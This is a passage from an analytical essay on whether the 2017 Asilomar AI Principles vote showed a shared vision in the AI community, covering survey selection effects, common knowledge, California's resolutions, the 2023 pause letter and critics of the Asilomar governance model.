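Later surveys of researchers have less data on preferences than on predicted dates. Grace found that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority, much as the Asilomar panellists had.

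In a poll of US adults that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released in October 2025, three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and they preferred oversight like that of medicines to self-regulation by the industry. The Institute's headline was that the public wants "Regulation (or Prohibition)" of expert-level and superhuman AI. These are different wishes, because regulators approve medicines that pass their tests. Someone who wants AI treated that way may be happy for companies to build superintelligence once they can show that it is safe, while someone who wants a prohibition may still object.

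The poll had an important advantage over the book's survey because it aimed at the general public rather than at people who had come across *Life 3.0*. The public may well want different things than the sort of people who went to Asilomar. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of its experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

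## What the polls were taken to show

The Future of Life Institute held the Asilomar meeting to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Anyone who reads the principles as proof that it did is relying on an argument like this:

1. At least 90% of the attendees supported each of the 23 principles.
2. The attendees' views stand for those of the AI community.
3. So the AI community shares a vision for AI.

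The Future of Life Institute's announcement reported the vote and left readers to infer that the vision existed. Tegmark comes closer to making the full argument in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*. He writes that the team wanted to learn "what, if anything, this diverse community agreed on", meaning the people at Asilomar, but a few pages later he describes how the AI community as a whole came together.

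### How much the choice of group matters

The best evidence on the second premise is a survey from 2012 and 2013, in which Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked four groups the same questions. They asked people to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point.

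| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 30 years (median chance) | Existential catastrophe (mean chance) | Even chance of machines matching people in most professions (median year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 90% | 24% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 60% | 18% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 55% | 6% | 2050 |
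| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 50% | 8% | 2050 |

The groups' median dates were within ten years of each other, but their answers about what would happen next were up to 40 percentage points apart. People who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI were much more confident that superintelligence would follow, and thought a catastrophe about three times as likely as the most-cited researchers did. (With only 29 replies from the most-cited researchers, the exact gap is uncertain.)

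Pooling the answers hides the differences between groups. The median for all respondents was 75%, but the AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so a different mix of groups could easily have given a different figure.

Some people also refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. These didn't support the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three responses are too few to settle the question. At Asilomar, someone who shared Dreyfus's view could have turned down the invitation, and the Institute didn't say in its announcement how many people did.

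This matters less for the vote on the principles than it would for a forecast. A researcher who puts the chance of rapid superintelligence at 50% has much the same reason to want strict controls on self-improving AI as one who puts it at 90%. Most of the principles would probably have done well with any large group of AI researchers, because their broad wording avoids the questions on which the groups differ. That wording makes the second premise more likely to be true but weakens the conclusion.

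### The same objection in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk polled its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

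One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook, and had given them a reading list with memos by prominent members of the same circle, some of which argued for this priority. The organisers then polled these attendees, the critic said, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject.

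An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. The organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic claimed. It is hard to tell which of them is right without a record of who read what before answering.

The complaint about invitations also applies to Asilomar, where about one in six attendees had won a safety grant from the hosts. The complaint about reading applies less well, because participants helped rewrite the Institute's first draft of the principles.

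### Why ask a selected group at all

The guests at Asilomar included leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, whereas a representative sample of AI researchers would consist mostly of people who will never decide whether a company trains a more powerful system. If these leaders support a principle against cutting corners on safety, outsiders can hold them to it, whether or not the typical researcher agrees.

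The guests also knew the subject and had time to discuss it. The Future of Life Institute defends its invitation-only conferences by saying that meetings of experts "can significantly improve common understanding". Guests could point out that a principle was ambiguous and get the wording changed, which respondents to an emailed questionnaire can't do.

This is a good case for holding the meeting, though the expertise in the room was more relevant to some principles than others. Someone who builds neural networks may know better than most people whether engineers can verify that a system is safe, but that doesn't give them special insight into how society should share the wealth from AI. If they own part of an AI company, they also have a financial interest in the answer.

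The defence also makes the second premise unnecessary, because the attendees matter for their knowledge and influence and don't have to be typical. But the vote is then evidence only that an influential group supported these sentences in January 2017.

### Agreement and common knowledge

Even a perfectly representative vote would not establish that the agreement amounted to a vision. Attendees acknowledged disagreement among experts in one of the principles, Capability Caution, which begins "There being no consensus".

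In an endnote, Tegmark quotes a similar draft that failed, "Consciousness caution", which warned against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings, again because there was no consensus. The drafters revised it many times and finally replaced the word "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it got only 88%. If all of the roughly 160 attendees voted, three or four more supporters would have put it on the list. Including only one of these cautions in the "shared vision" therefore depended heavily on the cutoff the organisers chose.

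Scott Alexander doubted whether the agreement existed, but in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* he says the conference created "common knowledge" of it either way. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

He illustrates the problem with a story from one of the talks. A postdoc worked on AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. Even if the postdoc had known this earlier, he might have kept quiet, because he couldn't be sure how the professor would react to his interest. When a roomful of researchers applauds a call to break the taboo, everyone there sees the applause and sees that everyone else does too.

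Strictly speaking, nobody can know something false, so if the agreement didn't exist, the meeting created a common belief rather than common knowledge. That could easily happen. Suppose half the people in a room privately think safety research is worthless but clap out of politeness. Everyone may leave thinking their colleagues are convinced, and the sceptics will be more reluctant to speak up next time.

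The final survey is better evidence than applause if people could answer it in private, but it is unclear from the Institute's announcement whether they could. The sign-up sheet passed round the auditorium afterwards was more open to peer pressure, since people signed it among their colleagues.

Tegmark describes much the same process more hopefully. He writes that in Puerto Rico, many researchers grew comfortable with AI safety once they realised that they belonged to a growing community of peers. At the time, he saw most of the AI community as people he needed to persuade, but on the last morning at Asilomar, he watched the participants listening to a discussion of AI and law and felt that they were "all on the same team". He thinks the principles could never have passed two years earlier, when the scariest word in the Puerto Rico open letter was "pitfalls".

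He may well be right about that, but the vote can't show whether researchers had changed their minds, become readier to say what they already thought, or been replaced by other guests. How researchers spent their own time is more informative. Tegmark reports scores of technical publications and dozens of workshops on AI safety between the two conferences. The Institute's grants paid for many of them, but a growing share came from researchers who invested their own time and resources. That is good evidence that researchers were really interested in the subject, although people can work on safety and still disagree about what kind of future they want.

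### California's two resolutions

State legislators soon cited the principles as the view of the world's AI experts. In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for AI and related policy. The Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate adopted it on 30 August by 39 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The resolution completed the legislative process on 7 September.

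In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute called California's endorsement "legislation" and a historic step, but acknowledged that the principles set no enforceable policies. The measure was a concurrent resolution that expressed the legislature's support and required only that copies be sent out.

The California Legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), relies on the signatures and doesn't mention the attendee vote. It cites endorsements from "more than 1,200 of the world's leading AI researchers", but "leading" is an embellishment because anyone could sign.

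A second attempt, the 2023 resolution, went further and described all 3,923 signatories from outside AI and robotics research as "leaders in government, industry, and academia". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their summary for *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) that "world leaders" had endorsed the list.

According to the same analysis, the measure does not specifically address the threat of extinction from AI, although the Risks principle explicitly mentions existential risks. Staff mainly saw the list as a guide to ethical technology. Legislators could evidently support it without sharing the Institute's main concern, much as some attendees had.

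The Assembly adopted the second resolution by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee nine days later but did not advance, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. The full legislature therefore endorsed the principles only once, in 2018.

### From a principle to a pause

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The Institute called the Asilomar principles "widely-endorsed", quoted the one on Importance, and argued that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care this principle requires.

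"Widely-endorsed" is accurate, given the thousands of signatures. But the argument for a pause also depends on a judgement about how much care is enough, which attendees never voted on. A supporter of the principle could have thought the labs were already careful enough in 2023, or that a pause would make things worse.

The Future of Life Institute claimed less agreement for its new letter. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it accepted that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter and doubted that full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible.

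### The Asilomar model and its critics

Blue and Hogan object to the whole approach, arguing that the Institute used the conference to promote longtermism, the view that people today should prioritize protecting humanity's distant future. They also argue that the process gave the public little chance to take part and strengthened the industry's control over the rules for AI.

The 2017 conference has been compared with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had called for a voluntary moratorium on the research in 1974. About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, then met to work out when it could safely resume. Their recommendations on containing new organisms became federal guidelines for research funding in 1976. AI followed the opposite order, with the principles in 2017 and the Future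 of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023.

The biochemist Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, thought it succeeded because it focused on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Its defenders say it made laboratories safer and spared scientists stricter regulation. Critics object that avoiding this regulation let scientists decide which questions the public should worry about. Berg warned that it would be too late for this approach once corporate scientists dominated a field. Blue and Hogan think AI had reached that point by 2017, and the number of company researchers at that year's meeting supports their view.

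Their claim that the AI meeting focused on existential risk and doomsday speculation is less convincing, since only five of the 23 principles come under longer-term issues. The charge of self-regulation also fits the principles better than the 2023 letter. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause, called for new regulators and said that decisions about AI development "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The institute still wanted the labs to help write the safety protocols, but with independent experts and outside audits.

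One of Blue and Hogan's complaints was that leading critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were missing from the conference. If the Institute had polled every AI researcher in the world and found the same 90% support, that would have answered this complaint. It would not have addressed their complaints about public participation and industry control, which concern who should govern AI, and it would still have left out everyone else affected by the technology.

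The complaint about agenda-setting applies to both the poll and the governance model. Participants could suggest new principles, but the Institute chose the participants and the starting list, which may have affected the result. A survey of researchers cannot settle whether governments should spend more effort on distant risks than on present harms, because that is a policy question.

In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Institute called for a prohibition on development until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in".
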